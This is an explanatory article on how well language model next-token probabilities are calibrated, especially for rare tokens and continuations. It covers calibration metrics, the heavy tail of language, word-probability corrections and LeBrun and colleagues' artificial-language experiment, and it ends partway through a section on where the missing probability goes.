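# How well language model probabilities fit rare and common continuations

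## What it means for a next-word probability to be right

A language model reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Chatbots write replies by drawing from these probabilities one piece at a time, and psychologists use them to measure how predictable a word is. The probabilities can closely match observed frequencies for common continuations and still be wrong by large factors for rare ones. Testing this requires a definition of the right probability and a way to compare a model's probabilities with it.

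Tokens are pieces of text, each a whole word or a fragment of one. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) puts the usual vocabulary at roughly 10,000 to 100,000 tokens. A model gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. These probabilities add up to 1 and form the model's next-token distribution. In *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, Jacobs and Grobol (2026) gave several models the unfinished sentence "He hated bees and feared encountering a". One model, from the openly available Pythia family, ranked "swarm" and "bee" highest, followed by "h", "was" and "colony". The fragments "h" and "was" possibly begin "hive" and "wasp".

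The probability of a longer continuation is the product of the probabilities of its parts. If a model reads "carpet" as "car" plus "pet", the probability of "carpet" is the probability of "car" times the probability of "pet" after "car". Nair and Oh (2026) point out in *Clozing the Gap* that this product can never exceed the probability of "car". They therefore also multiply by the probability that a space follows and the word ends there, which distinguishes the word "car" from "car" as the start of a longer word.

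Aboulalaâ defines the right probability of a sequence as its relative frequency among all passages of the same length in the language. A high probability therefore means that a continuation is typical, not necessarily that it is true. Nobody can find these probabilities by counting, because most contexts longer than a few words occur only once.

### Scoring a model without knowing the truth

Training gets around this by scoring the model on the token that came next. The score, called log loss, is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits, so a model loses 1 bit for a token it gave a probability of 50%, and 2 bits for one it gave 25%. For a single word, this quantity is called surprisal. Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026), in *surprisal is Not a Theory*, describe the hypothesis that made surprisal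 popular in psychology, namely that words with high surprisal take longer to read.

Some log loss is unavoidable, because text is partly unpredictable. Suppose "tea" and "coffee" each follow some phrase half the time. A model that gives each 50% loses 1 bit on average, and no model can do better. A model that gives 75% to "tea" and 25% to "coffee" loses 1.21 bits. The extra 0.21 bits is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the log loss added by predicting with one distribution when another is true. It is zero only when the two are identical, so a model that minimised log loss perfectly would in principle have the right probabilities everywhere.

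A base model is trained only to predict text in this way. Given the question "What is the capital of France?", it may well continue with a second quiz question, since lists of questions are common on the web. A post-trained model, which is trained further to follow instructions or earn rewards, would answer the question. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that the replies of post-trained models usually open conversationally, with "Certainly" or "Sure". The probability of "Sure" as a first token then reflects the style the model was trained to use more than how often "Sure" follows such questions in ordinary text.

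### Rare tokens, unlikely continuations and rare sequences

"Rare" can describe a token, a continuation or a whole sequence. A rare token is one that seldom occurs in text overall, though it may be likely in a particular context. For example, "Lumpur" is rare in English but almost certain after "Kuala".

An unlikely continuation has a low probability in its context, and it may be an everyday word. The psychologists Brothers and Kuperberg built 216 sets of three sentences that vary the context and keep the final target word the same. Nair and Oh reproduce one set:

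- "Her vision is terrible and she has to wear glasses in class."
- "She looks very different when she has to wear glasses in class."
- "Her mother was adamant that she has to wear glasses in class."

"Glasses" is equally common in English whichever sentence it appears in, but its cloze probability, the share of people who supply the word when asked to continue the sentence, depends on the context. Brothers and Kuperberg collected about 90 responses per sentence. Averaged over all the sets, people supplied the target word around 91% of the time in the most helpful context, 20% in the middle one and 1% in the least helpful. A model that gave the same word those probabilities would have surprisals of 0.14, 2.3 and 6.6 bits. "Glasses" is hard to predict when the 
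sentence says only that a mother is adamant about what her daughter wears, because many other words would fit.

A sequence can be rare even if it contains no rare tokens or unlikely continuations. Aboulalaâ considers a text in which the most probable token has a probability of 45% at every step. Always taking that token gives the most probable path, but seven such steps have a probability of 0.45^7, about 0.4%, and a hundred have a probability of about 2 in 10^35. Any particular long text is improbable. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, give the example of a sentence about a pond in Parc Lafontaine filled with Diet Coke. Probably nobody had written it before, though its words are mostly ordinary and its grammar is correct.

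### Calibration and how to read it off a plot

Most tests pool many contexts because the true probability in a single context can't be measured. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 20% chance happen 20% of the time. Testing this in a language model means collecting every case where it gave some token a probability of about 20% and counting how often that token came next.

The standard reliability diagram plots observed frequency on the vertical axis against stated probability on the horizontal axis. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) describe the usual method, which divides the forecasts into bins and plots the share of events that occurred in each bin against the bin's average forecast. A calibrated forecaster's points lie on or near the diagonal. For example, if 800 events occur in 1,000 forecasts of about 80%, the point is on the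 diagonal. If only 650 occur, the point is below it, and the forecasts were too high. A point above the diagonal means the forecasts were too low. The expected calibration error summarizes the plot as the average distance from the diagonal.

The diagram's shape can depend heavily on the choice of bins. Dimitriadis and colleagues plotted the same set of rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 equally wide bins and got three drastically different diagrams. They propose an algorithm that chooses the bins from the data, assuming only that the observed frequency never falls as the forecast probability rises.

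For rare continuations, the scale of the axes is a worse problem. Suppose a model gives 1% to continuations that occur 0.1% of the time. That probability is ten times too high, but it is plotted less than one percentage point from the diagonal, where the eye cannot distinguish it from a correct one. A common version of the test checks only the forecaster's top choice. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) note in *Beyond calibration* that this version therefore gives no information about whether the smaller probabilities are calibrated.

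*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes base models as reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, a common test. It reports that instruction training and training on human ratings make calibration worse, even when accuracy improves. The theory in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) is consistent with these results. It predicts calibration only for models trained on log loss, and gives no reason to expect it after training on rewards or preferences, although it does not rule it out.

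### A calibrated model can be wrong in every context

A model can be perfectly calibrated even if its probability is wrong in every context, because calibration depends only on averages. Suppose a model gives a continuation a 10% probability in two contexts that occur equally often, but the true chance is 19% in one and 1% in the other. Over 1,000 occurrences of each context, the continuation appears about 190 times in the first and 10 times in the second. That is 200 times in 2,000, or 10%, which matches the model's probability.

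Perez-Lebel and colleagues illustrate the point with a cancer test. When a calibrated test gives patients a 60% risk, 60% of them have cancer, but they may consist of one group in which everyone has it and another in which only 20% do. The resulting error is called grouping loss, and it is one of three parts of log loss. Calibration loss measures how far the stated probabilities are from the observed frequencies. Grouping loss measures how much the true probabilities vary around those frequencies, and the third part is unavoidable.

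In the two-context example, the model's average loss is 0.469 bits per prediction. Of this, 0.391 bits are unavoidable, 0.078 are grouping loss, and none is calibration loss. The forecast is off by nine percentage points in both contexts, but the grouping loss differs. It is 0.05 bits where the true chance is 19% and the forecast is about half that, and 0.10 bits where the true chance is 1% and the forecast is ten times that.

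Whether the model looks good or bad depends on how the evaluator sorts the 2,000 cases.

| Sorting | Group | Average forecast | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| By forecast | all 2,000 cases | 10% | 10% |
| By true chance | 1,000 cases at 19% | 10% | 19% |
| By true chance | 1,000 cases at 1% | 10% | 1% |
| By outcome | 200 cases where it occurred | 10% | 100% |
| By outcome | 1,800 cases where it did not | 10% | 0% |

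The test of calibration sorts cases by forecast, and the model passes it. When the same cases are sorted by true chance, the model's forecasts look too low for the likelier event and too high for the less likely one. Both results are correct, because the first measures how often an event happens given the forecast, while the second measures the average forecast given the event's true chance.

Psychologists met the same problem in studies of human judgement. Some studies grouped cases by their objective probability and found people underconfident, while others grouped them by stated probability and found people overconfident. Erev et al. (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, reanalysed three studies and found both results in the same data. They attribute both to random error in the stated probabilities. Many very high stated probabilities are high partly because of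 upward error, so the events happen less often than stated. When an event's true probability is very high, the stated probability has little room to exceed it, so stated probabilities average lower than the true ones.

A language model that cannot tell two contexts apart produces a similar pattern even without noise, as the 19% and 1% example shows. An experiment that sorts continuations by true probability may find that a model gives too much probability to unlikely continuations and too little to likely ones. These errors in individual contexts are real, but they do not by themselves show that the model is miscalibrated.

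### Why a surprising ending is not an error

The last two rows of the table need more suspicion because sorting by outcome makes any honest forecast look bad. Sorting by outcome means looking only at the cases where something happened and asking what the forecast had been, as people naturally do after a surprise. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) gives the example of a supermarket that predicts the daily sales of each item. Every item that sold nothing had a forecast above zero, so they all look over-predicted, even if the forecasts were perfect.

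Scoring forecasts only on cases with extreme outcomes can also make bad forecasters look better than good ones. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, simulated 10,000 observations, each the sum of a part that a forecaster could know and a part that was pure chance. One forecaster predicted the knowable part exactly. Another, the "extremist", always added 2.5 to that prediction. Over all observations, the exact forecaster's average error was 0.64 and the extremist's was 2.51. Over the highest 5% of observations, the extremist did better, with an average error of 1.16 compared with 1.35 for the exact forecaster.

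The same reversal happens with an ending like "glasses" after the adamant mother. If its true chance is 1%, a model that gives it 1% loses 6.6 bits when it appears, while a model that gives it 10% loses only 3.3, so anyone who examined only those occasions would prefer the second model. On the other 99 occasions in 100, the second model loses more because it reserved too much probability for an ending that did not come. Over all occasions, it loses 0.18 bits on average, against 0.08 for the first model. An ending with a true chance of 1% should get 1%, and high surprisal is the correct response when it appears. Giving such endings 10% or 0.01% would be an error, but a single occurrence can't show which error a model has made.

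### The heavy tail of language

Errors on rare continuations matter because there are so many of these continuations that their probabilities add up. The few most probable continuations in a context form the head of the distribution, and the many improbable ones form the tail. Ten thousand continuations with a probability of 0.001% each have a combined probability of 10%. LeBrun and colleagues describe a heavy tail, in which individually improbable events together carry a significant share of the total probability, as a basic property of language.

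Some short word sequences in a test text never occur in the training text. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) measured this on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia text divided into training and test parts. In the test part, 6% of the two-word sequences and 31% of the three-word sequences were absent from the training part. Such figures can easily be too low, because large collections contain duplicated passages that can appear in both parts. *Evaluating $n$-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (2024) examined the Pile, a much larger training corpus, and found that a quarter of the 1,000-token documents held back for validation shared a run of 50 tokens with the training text.

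The chance of meeting a new sequence falls only slowly as the amount of data grows. Speakers can build new sentences without limit from finite experience, and LeBrun and colleagues think it likely that this chance would stay above zero even in samples many orders of magnitude larger than all the text available for training. A model that copied the frequencies in its training text would give every new sequence a probability of zero. A model therefore has to assign some probability to sequences absent from its training text, including how much each should get.

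The tail also matters for generated text. Aboulalaâ puts its share of a typical next-token distribution at a few percent. At 3%, a 500-token text would contain about 15 tokens from the tail, and the chance of it containing none would be around 2 in 10 million. Aboulalaâ treats these as implausible tokens that can derail the rest of the text, which is why many systems cut off the tail before drawing. But people use improbable words too, so some tail tokens belong in any natural text, and the damage comes from putting probability on the wrong ones.

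LeBrun and colleagues note that a model can have a good average score on held-out text while the probabilities it gives to individual rare sequences remain unchecked. Checking them directly would require the true probability of sentences like the one about the pond, for which no count exists. An experiment on rare sequences therefore needs a substitute for the true probabilities.

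## Counting tokens: calibration across the whole vocabulary

The simplest substitute is to take tokens that a model gave a certain probability, such as 1%, and count how often they came next in text the model did not train on. Researchers have to decide which of the model's probabilities to include, and the usual choice leaves out nearly all of them.

At every position in a text, a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens produces 100,000 probabilities, one for each token. The standard expected calibration error (ECE) uses only the largest probability at each position. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), for example, sorts these top probabilities into 21 equally wide bins.

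### Three scores on a toy vocabulary

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Full-ECE*, compare the standard score with two that cover the whole vocabulary. Suppose the test text has N positions and the vocabulary has K tokens. For each bin m, let n be the number of entries in it, C their average probability, and A the share of them whose token came next. ECE is then

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |Aₘ − Cₘ|

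where each position contributes only its top entry. Classwise ECE computes this sum separately for every token k, using that token's entry at every position, and averages the results over the vocabulary:

Classwise ECE = (1/K) × Σₖ Σₘ (nₖₘ / N) × |Aₖₘ − Cₖₘ|

Full-ECE has the same form as ECE, but each bin holds the entries of all tokens together:

Full-ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |Aₘ − Cₘ|, over all K × N entries

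Imagine a language with four tokens and a model that gives them the same probabilities at all 1,000 positions of a test text.

| Token | Model's probability | Times it came next | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 60% | 600 | 0 |
| coffee | 30% | 260 | 4 |
| milk | 5% | 130 | 8 |
| cocoa | 5% | 10 | 4 |

With ten equally wide bins, ECE is zero, because "tea" is always the top token and its probability is right. Classwise ECE is the average of the four gaps, or 4 points. For Full-ECE, "milk" and "cocoa" share the bin from 0 to 10%, which has 2,000 entries with an average probability of 5%. Of these, 140 (7%) came true. The bin's gap of 2 points has a weight of 2,000/1,000, so it adds 4 points. "Coffee" adds another 4, for a total of 8.

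This total can't be compared with the other two scores because Liu and colleagues divide by the number of positions, although each position contributes K entries. Their weights therefore add up to K, the size of the vocabulary, instead of 1. Dividing by the number of entries gives 2 points, half the classwise figure. The other half is missing because the probability of "milk" was too low and that of "cocoa" too high, and these errors cancelled in the bin they shared.

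The Full-ECE formula also doesn't match its definition. Liu and colleagues define Full-ECE by drawing a token from the model's own distribution, which should make a 60% entry count twelve times as much as a 5% entry, but their formula counts all entries equally. Kumar and Sarawagi (2019), in *Calibration of Encoder Decoder Models for Neural Machine Translation*, had already proposed a score with the probability weights, and warned that treating every entry as a separate, equal prediction is uninformative. On the toy data their score is 1.4 points, of which "coffee" contributes 1.2. Weighting by probability therefore solves one problem, but errors in the tail then have almost no effect on the score.

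### The evidence for Full-ECE

Liu and colleagues object to classwise ECE mainly because most tokens are too rare for it. In a test set of 5,000 sentences, 30% of the vocabulary never appeared and another 41% appeared one to ten times. Even ten occurrences give a token's frequency only to within about a third, and classwise ECE divides those ten among several bins. It then adds up the absolute gaps between predicted probability and observed frequency, so gaps that arise by chance accumulate.

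They then varied the number of bins from 5 to 500 on two models, with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters. Classwise ECE had a standard deviation of 41% of its average on the smaller model and 45% on the larger one, compared with 7.6% and 8.4% for Full-ECE. Full-ECE is clearly steadier, but a steady score can still miss the errors of interest.

They also computed Full-ECE, with ten bins, at successive stages in the training of Baichuan-2 7B, an openly available model, and it fell consistently. Liu and colleagues count this in the metric's favour because they think a good metric should improve as a model becomes more capable. This is doubtful for calibration, since a useless model can score perfectly. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) point out in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* that a model which ignores the context and always predicts each token's overall frequency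 is fully calibrated.

### What the lowest bin hides

With ten equal bins, the lowest covers probabilities from 0 to 10%. At most nine tokens can have more than 10% each, so in a vocabulary of 100,000, at least 99,991 tokens fall into the lowest bin at every position. Using 500 bins hardly helps. The lowest bin then ends at 0.2%, and at most 499 tokens can exceed that, so it still holds more than 99.5% of the vocabulary.

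That bin contributes its gap times its number of entries, divided by N. This equals the difference between the total probability the model gave to tokens in the bin, averaged over positions, and the share of positions where one of those tokens came next. Full-ECE therefore checks how much probability the model gives to the tail as a whole, but not how the model divides it among the tokens there.

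Suppose that in the toy language "coffee" had come next 300 times, "milk" 90 times and "cocoa" 10 times. The shared bin would then have 100 occurrences in 2,000 entries, exactly the 5% the model predicted, so Full-ECE would be zero. But "milk" would be almost twice as common as predicted and "cocoa" one-fifth as common, so classwise ECE would be 2 points. A large model could also get a Full-ECE of zero if it took probability from sensible rare words and gave it to nonsensical ones, as long as the total probability was right.

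One alternative is to use equal-count bins, whose widths vary so that each holds the same number of entries. Kranzlein, Liu and Schneider (2021), in *Making Heads and Tails of Models with Marginal Calibration for Sparse Tagsets*, used them on two models that label each word in a sentence with one of several hundred grammatical or semantic tags. More than 98% of the models' probabilities were below 0.01%. Kranzlein and colleagues discarded every probability below 1% before binning, because otherwise many bins would have contained only near-zero entries. This cutoff is reasonable for comparing plausible tags, but it excludes the low-probability tail from the calibration measurement.

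Without such a cutoff, ten equal-count bins would fail for a language model too. The top bin would hold an average of 10,000 tokens per position, mixing near-certain predictions with very improbable ones. Logarithmic bins, such as 1% to 10% and 0.1% to 1%, suit the tail better. Dividing observed frequency by average probability in each bin makes a tenfold error look equally large at every level. But errors on different tokens can still cancel within a bin, and measuring frequencies in the lowest bins takes a great deal of text.

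### How much text a rare event needs

The number of predictions needed to check a probability can be estimated from the expected number of occurrences. If an event should happen 25 times, chance alone typically moves the count by about the square root of 25, or 5, which is 20%. Checking a probability to within 20% therefore takes about 25 occurrences, which means 2,500 predictions for a probability of 1 in 100 and 250,000 for 1 in 10,000. Even then, about one estimate in three would be off by more than 20%. Getting within 20% on 95% of attempts takes nearly 100 occurrences, or about a million predictions for a probability of 1 in 10,000.

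The sample sizes recommended for ordinary classification are far too small for rare tokens. Kranzlein and colleagues cite a recommendation of 200 samples per bin. If a bin holds 200 predictions of 50%, the observed frequency is typically within 3.5 percentage points of the true one. But if each prediction is 1 in 10,000, the expected number of occurrences is 0.02, so the test would almost always find none.

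Large errors take less data to find. If a model gives an event a 1 in 10,000 chance in each of 50,000 predictions, the event should happen about five times. If the true chance is ten times higher, it will happen about 50 times, too many to put down to chance. An overestimate is harder to confirm because there are so few occurrences to count. If the event never happened, that would be fairly strong evidence that the model's estimate was too high, since a correct forecast would give that result only 0.7% of the time.

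Pooling different tokens makes it practical to collect this many entries. If 100 tokens have a probability near 1 in 10,000 at each position, 2,500 positions provide the 250,000 entries. But the result is then an average over all the tokens that received that probability. Checking one particular token requires 250,000 positions where the model gave it that probability. For much rarer outputs, counting becomes impractical and researchers need special sampling methods.

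### Trying to correct the probabilities

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested for miscalibration by leaving each model unchanged and fitting a correction that turned its probabilities into new ones without using the context. They then measured the log loss of the corrected probabilities on held-out texts. If the correction lowers the log loss, the original probabilities were miscalibrated by at least the size of the reduction.

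They tested 45 publicly available pretrained models, with 7 million to 72 billion parameters, on about 90,000 predictions each. Correcting only the top token's probability reduced log loss by at most 0.044%, and slightly increased it for one model. More flexible corrections, which could adjust the whole distribution, reduced it by less than 0.34%.

This is good evidence that the models' most probable continuations are well calibrated, but much weaker evidence about the others. The top-token correction scales all the remaining probabilities by the same factor, so it cannot detect errors among them. The flexible corrections can, but Ravanbakhsh and colleagues note that a small improvement from these corrections puts no upper limit on the error that remains. Rare events also provide little data, since 90,000 predictions contain only about nine occurrences of any one event with a chance of 1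 in 10,000.

Errors in the tail also add little to log loss. Giving a probability of 1 in 1,000 to a token whose true chance is 1 in 10,000 adds about 0.001 bits per prediction. Pythia-12B, one of the models tested, had a log loss of about 3.3 bits per token, so a 0.34% reduction is about 0.011 bits. That would be consistent with about ten such errors at every position.

### Splitting tokens by frequency

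Sorting by probability alone mixes rare tokens with common ones that happen to be unlikely in their context. To find out whether calibration is worse for rare tokens, researchers have to sort tokens by how often they occur in text overall. They can then test calibration using the probabilities the model gave rare tokens at every position, whether or not those tokens came next, or using every position where the model chose a rare token. Using only the positions where the correct next token was rare does not test calibration, because it selects cases by their outcome.

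Kranzlein and colleagues included every predicted probability above their 1% cutoff. They divided the tags into five groups by frequency in the training data, each covering roughly a fifth of the labelled words. In the grammatical model, the most frequent group contained one tag and the rarest contained 382. That model's root-mean-square calibration gap was 1.8 percentage points in the most frequent group and 4.0 in the rarest. The semantic model's gaps were 3.6 and 5.5 points. Both models were therefore less well calibrated on rare tags when they gave those tags a probability above 1%, but the study did not test lower probabilities.

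The early evidence on calibration across whole vocabularies comes from machine translation systems that predate today's language models. Kumar and Sarawagi sorted vocabulary entries by predicted probability, which is a valid test of calibration on unlikely continuations but not on rare tokens. Two older systems built on recurrent networks gave too little probability to unlikely entries and too much to likely ones. A Transformer, the design that language models now use, did the opposite.

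A likely reason is that the Transformer's training target gave 90% to the correct token and spread the other 10% over the rest of the vocabulary, which raises the probabilities in the tail. The direction of the error therefore seems to have depended on the training method. The worst-calibrated token was a common one, the end-of-sentence marker. When one of the recurrent systems gave it a probability of 90% to 95%, it was correct only 60% of the time.

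In *On the Inference Calibration of Neural Machine Translation*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2020) sorted the tokens that their Transformers produced into three groups by frequency: the 3,000 most frequent tokens, the next 9,000, and the rest. In Chinese-to-English translation, tokens outside the top 3,000 made up 12.4% of all tokens but 22.7% of those labelled overestimated. Rare tokens were also more often underestimated, though less so in language pairs with more training data.

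These labels are weaker evidence than they appear. Wang and colleagues compared confidence with accuracy in each bin across all tokens, then gave every token its bin's label. A rare token counted as overestimated if it fell in a range where the model was overconfident in general. The result shows which ranges rare tokens tend to fall in, not how often the model was right about them. Calibration also depended on the setting. In English-to-German translation, the ECE was 1.39% when the model continued reference translations and 15.83% when it continued its own.

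### Retrieval and recent frequency splits

One proposed remedy for rare tokens is the kNN-LM, or nearest-neighbour language model, which stores a numerical summary of every context in a large text along with the token that followed. To make a prediction, it finds the stored contexts most similar to the current one, turns their next tokens into a second set of probabilities, and averages these with the original language model's probabilities.

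In *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models*, Nishida, Morishita and colleagues (2025) added retrieval to GPT2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using a store of about 117 million tokens from Wikipedia and giving retrieval a weight of 25%. Perplexity, a measure derived from log loss, improved from 17.30 to 15.68. The improvement came from common tokens, while predictions of rare ones got worse. "FreeBSD", the name of an operating system, appears six times in the store. Where it was the correct next token, the model gave it an average probability of 32% and retrieval gave it 2.9%, so the combination gave about 25%. For "song", which appears 67,141 times, retrieval raised the average from 42% to about 45%.

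The main cause was that retrieval often failed to find rare tokens. Even among the 1,024 nearest contexts, tokens with fewer than ten occurrences were missing more than half the time, and a missing token gets a retrieval probability of zero. The few contexts of rare tokens were scattered among those of other tokens.

Nishida and colleagues sorted by the correct token, so their figures cannot show whether 32% for "FreeBSD" was too high or too low. They do show that an average score can improve while predictions of rare tokens get worse in the cases where those tokens appear.

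Results for newer models, split by token frequency, leave the same question open. *Learnability-Informed Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports the average confidence of LLaDA, a model that fills in masked tokens instead of writing strictly from left to right. Its confidence rises from 68% for rare tokens to 88% for the most frequent. Lower confidence is appropriate if rare tokens are harder to predict, but the paper reports these averages without the matching accuracy. *Adam's Law* (2026) assumes that errors in token probabilities grow as tokens get rarer, and describes measuring those errors directly as an open problem.

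In *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, Kar (2026) studied a small model trained on artificial data, dividing its average probability for each token over all training contexts by the token's actual frequency. For tokens rarer than about 1 in 5,000, the average probability was typically only a fifteenth of the frequency. The cause was a setting in the training algorithm, Adam, that determines how quickly the size of past updates stops influencing new ones. When that influence lasted longer, the average probability for the same tokens was about 94% of their frequency.

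This comparison counts every entry, so it does test calibration, though errors in different contexts could still cancel out. Kar leaves open whether large models show the effect. They train on millions of tokens per step, which would limit the effect to extremely rare tokens.

### From tokens to words

People read and predict words, so comparing a model with people requires converting token probabilities into word probabilities. This conversion affects rare words most because they tend to have more tokens. For 10,000 words drawn at random from an English dictionary database, *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) found averages of between two and three tokens per word (0.35 to 0.45 words per token). Many of the most common words are single tokens.

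Most vocabularies attach the space to the beginning of a token, so the token " car" shows where a word starts but not where it ends. Multiplying token probabilities can therefore never make "carpet" likelier than "car", even in a sentence about flooring.

Suppose the model gives the token " car" a probability of 2% in such a sentence. After " car", it gives "pet" 90% and all the tokens that would begin a new word a total of 5%. Multiplying the token probabilities gives 2% for the word "car" and 1.8% for "carpet". These sum to 3.8%, even though both words start with the token " car", which has only a 2% chance of coming next. Oh and Schuler (2024) prove in *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound* that word probabilities computed this way can add up to more than 1 over the whole vocabulary.

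The solution is to count the end of the word:

P(word) = P(its tokens) × P(a new word starts after it) / P(a new word starts before it)

The denominator is needed because the preceding tokens may not show whether the previous word has ended. Here we can take the denominator as 1. The probability of "car" is then 2% × 5%, or 0.1%. If a new word follows "carpet" 95% of the time, the probability of "carpet" is 1.8% × 95%, or 1.7%, so "carpet" is now correctly the more likely word. This figure is still slightly inexact, because a model could also spell "carpet" with other tokens, and an exact figure would include every spelling.

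Pimentel and Meister (2024), in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*, derived the same correction and used it to repeat two earlier analyses, one of reading times and one of word lengths. The measurements changed by statistically significant amounts, but the conclusions did not. But averages over many words can hide large errors on a few. The uncorrected figure for "car" above is 20 times too high, and anyone who used such figures to test rare continuations would wrongly attribute the error to the model.

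Errors in token probabilities also compound when the probabilities are multiplied to get the probability of a word. If a rare word has three tokens and the model gives each of them 1.5 times the right probability, the word gets about 3.4 times the right probability. Grouping results by token frequency can leave such a word out of the rare group, because its tokens may all be common.

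## An artificial language whose true probabilities are known

The true probability of an English sentence is unknown, but a language model can compute the exact probability of any sentence it could generate. LeBrun and colleagues therefore used one model to define an artificial language. They trained other models on sentences sampled from it and compared the probabilities those models assigned to sentences with the exact ones.

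LeBrun and colleagues used GPT2-medium, a Transformer design from 2019, as the artificial language. They trained it from scratch on 1.5 million sentences from OpenWebText, a collection of web text, and then drew new sentences from it one token at a time, at a temperature of 0.85. Temperature divides a model's raw scores before they become probabilities, and values below 1 make likely tokens even more likely. The researchers chose this temperature to bring the language's entropy, the average log loss that even a perfect model would have, closer to that of natural language.

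In this language, the sentence "so what's going to happen?" has a log probability of −17.4, which is a probability of about 1 in 37 million. The sentence "to me, the fisheries are in the midst of a global financial crisis" has a log probability of −41.5, or about 1 in 10^18.

For each sentence x, the error is the log of the probability the learner gives it minus the log of its true probability:

error(x) = log p_M(x) − log p_L(x)

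Here M is the learner and L is the language. A negative error is an underestimate and a positive error is an overestimate. Suppose a learner gave the fisheries sentence a log probability of −44.5. The error would be −44.5 + 41.5 = −3. With natural logarithms, the learner's probability would be e^−3 times the true one, or about a twentieth of it.

The learners were GPT-2 models of several sizes and an LSTM (an older recurrent design) with about 110 million parameters. The GPT2-medium learner has the same design as the model that defines the language, so in principle it could copy the language exactly. Any error it makes therefore comes from how it learned, not from a lack of capacity.

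### Errors that grow with rarity

LeBrun and colleagues first trained the learners on a million sentences, then tested them on 500,000 new ones. The learners underestimated the probability of most of the new sentences, and they did so more severely for rarer ones. GPT2-medium did only slightly better than the smaller GPT-2, and the difference was usually within the margin of error.

After about five passes through the data, GPT2-medium's average error on sentences from the training set was close to zero, for rare and common sentences alike. On new sentences, the error never reached zero, and the difference in error between rare and common ones stayed about the same.

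LeBrun and colleagues interpret the first result as near-perfect recovery of the true probabilities, but memorisation could also produce it. If a million training sentences are all different, log loss on them is lowest when each gets a probability of one in a million. For the fisheries sentence, that would be a trillion times too high. If a model starts with probabilities that are too low and gradually memorises its training sentences, its probabilities have to pass through the correct values as they rise.

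To test whether a shortage of data explained the errors, LeBrun and colleagues gave the learners 500,000 fresh sentences in each of 60 rounds, 30 million in total. The errors shrank and then levelled off over most of the range. Between the first experiment and this one, GPT2-medium's perplexity on new sentences fell from 25.4 to 21.6, while the LSTM's fell only from 36.5 to 35.0.

This design did better than the plateau when the model had already been trained on ordinary English. A publicly available GPT2-medium with that training reached a perplexity of 20.9 after seeing just one million sentences of the artificial language. It too underestimated the probabilities of most new sentences, and underestimated those of rare ones more.

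### Why the average error had to be negative

Some underestimation was certain before the experiment began. The average error over sentences drawn from the language is

Σₓ p_L(x) × [log p_M(x) − log p_L(x)] = −KL(p_L ‖ p_M)

KL divergence is positive for any imperfect learner, so every such learner underestimates on average. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) explains that this average with its sign reversed is the usual estimate of the KL divergence between two language models. The paper also notes that the log ratio for a single sentence can be positive or negative.

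The asymmetry arises because the learner's probabilities must sum to 1. The ratio of the learner's probability to the true one, averaged over sentences drawn from the language, therefore can't exceed 1, so the learner can overestimate the probability of at most one such sentence in ten by a factor of ten or more. No similar limit applies to underestimates.

This argument does not determine which sentences have the largest errors. Suppose a language has one common sentence with a probability of 90% and ten rare ones with 1% each, and a learner gives the common sentence 80% and each rare one 2%. The average error is −0.04, negative as it must be, but the learner underestimates the common sentence and overestimates the rare ones by a factor of two. Since the learners in the experiment could have erred in this way, it is informative that they instead underestimated sentences more the rarer they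 were.

### Longer sentences or rarer ones?

Long sentences tend to be rare, and small errors compound over their tokens, so errors grow with rarity even when the learner is equally good at every token. Suppose a learner's average error is −0.1 per token, so it gives each token about 90% of its true probability. A 10-token sentence has an error of −1 and gets 37% of its true probability, while a 50-token sentence has an error of −5 and gets 0.7%.

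LeBrun and colleagues tested this explanation by multiplying the average error per token by sentence length. The errors on long sentences were larger than this predicted, so compounding of a constant error cannot explain all the growth. But the test shows only that the error per token is larger in longer sentences. They do not compare rare and common sentences of the same length, which would be needed to separate length from rarity, so much of the growth could still be due to length.

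Experiments on simpler artificial languages suggest that rarity also matters. In *Unraveling Syntax* (2025), a small Transformer learned a language with a known grammar. The model predicted what came next equally well after short and long beginnings, but did worse after very deeply nested ones, which are rare in that language. However, deep nesting may be difficult for reasons other than rarity.

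Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks*, controlled rarity directly. They generated their languages with probabilistic automata, simple machines that produce strings by moving at random between states. With ordinary samples from many automata, the error on a symbol at first rose as the symbol became more frequent in training, peaked at around 250 occurrences, and then fell. This pattern was misleading because the automata that seldom produced the symbol were also easier to learn.

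Snæbjarnarson and colleagues then set the number of times the symbol occurred, without changing the mix of automata. This time the error fell as the symbol became more frequent, even at low counts. In these small languages, rarity in the training data itself made a symbol harder to learn. The reversal shows that comparing rare and common items in ordinary samples can give the wrong answer, a reason to be cautious about the size of the effect in LeBrun's experiment.

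### Where the missing probability went

If a learner gives too little probability to the sentences of the language, it must give too much to other sequences. LeBrun and colleagues looked for the missing probability in scrambled text. They made 30 successive random edits to each of the 500,000 test sentences and scored the result after every edit, for a total of 15 million sequences. Each edit swapped two tokens, deleted one, inserted a random one or replaced one with another.

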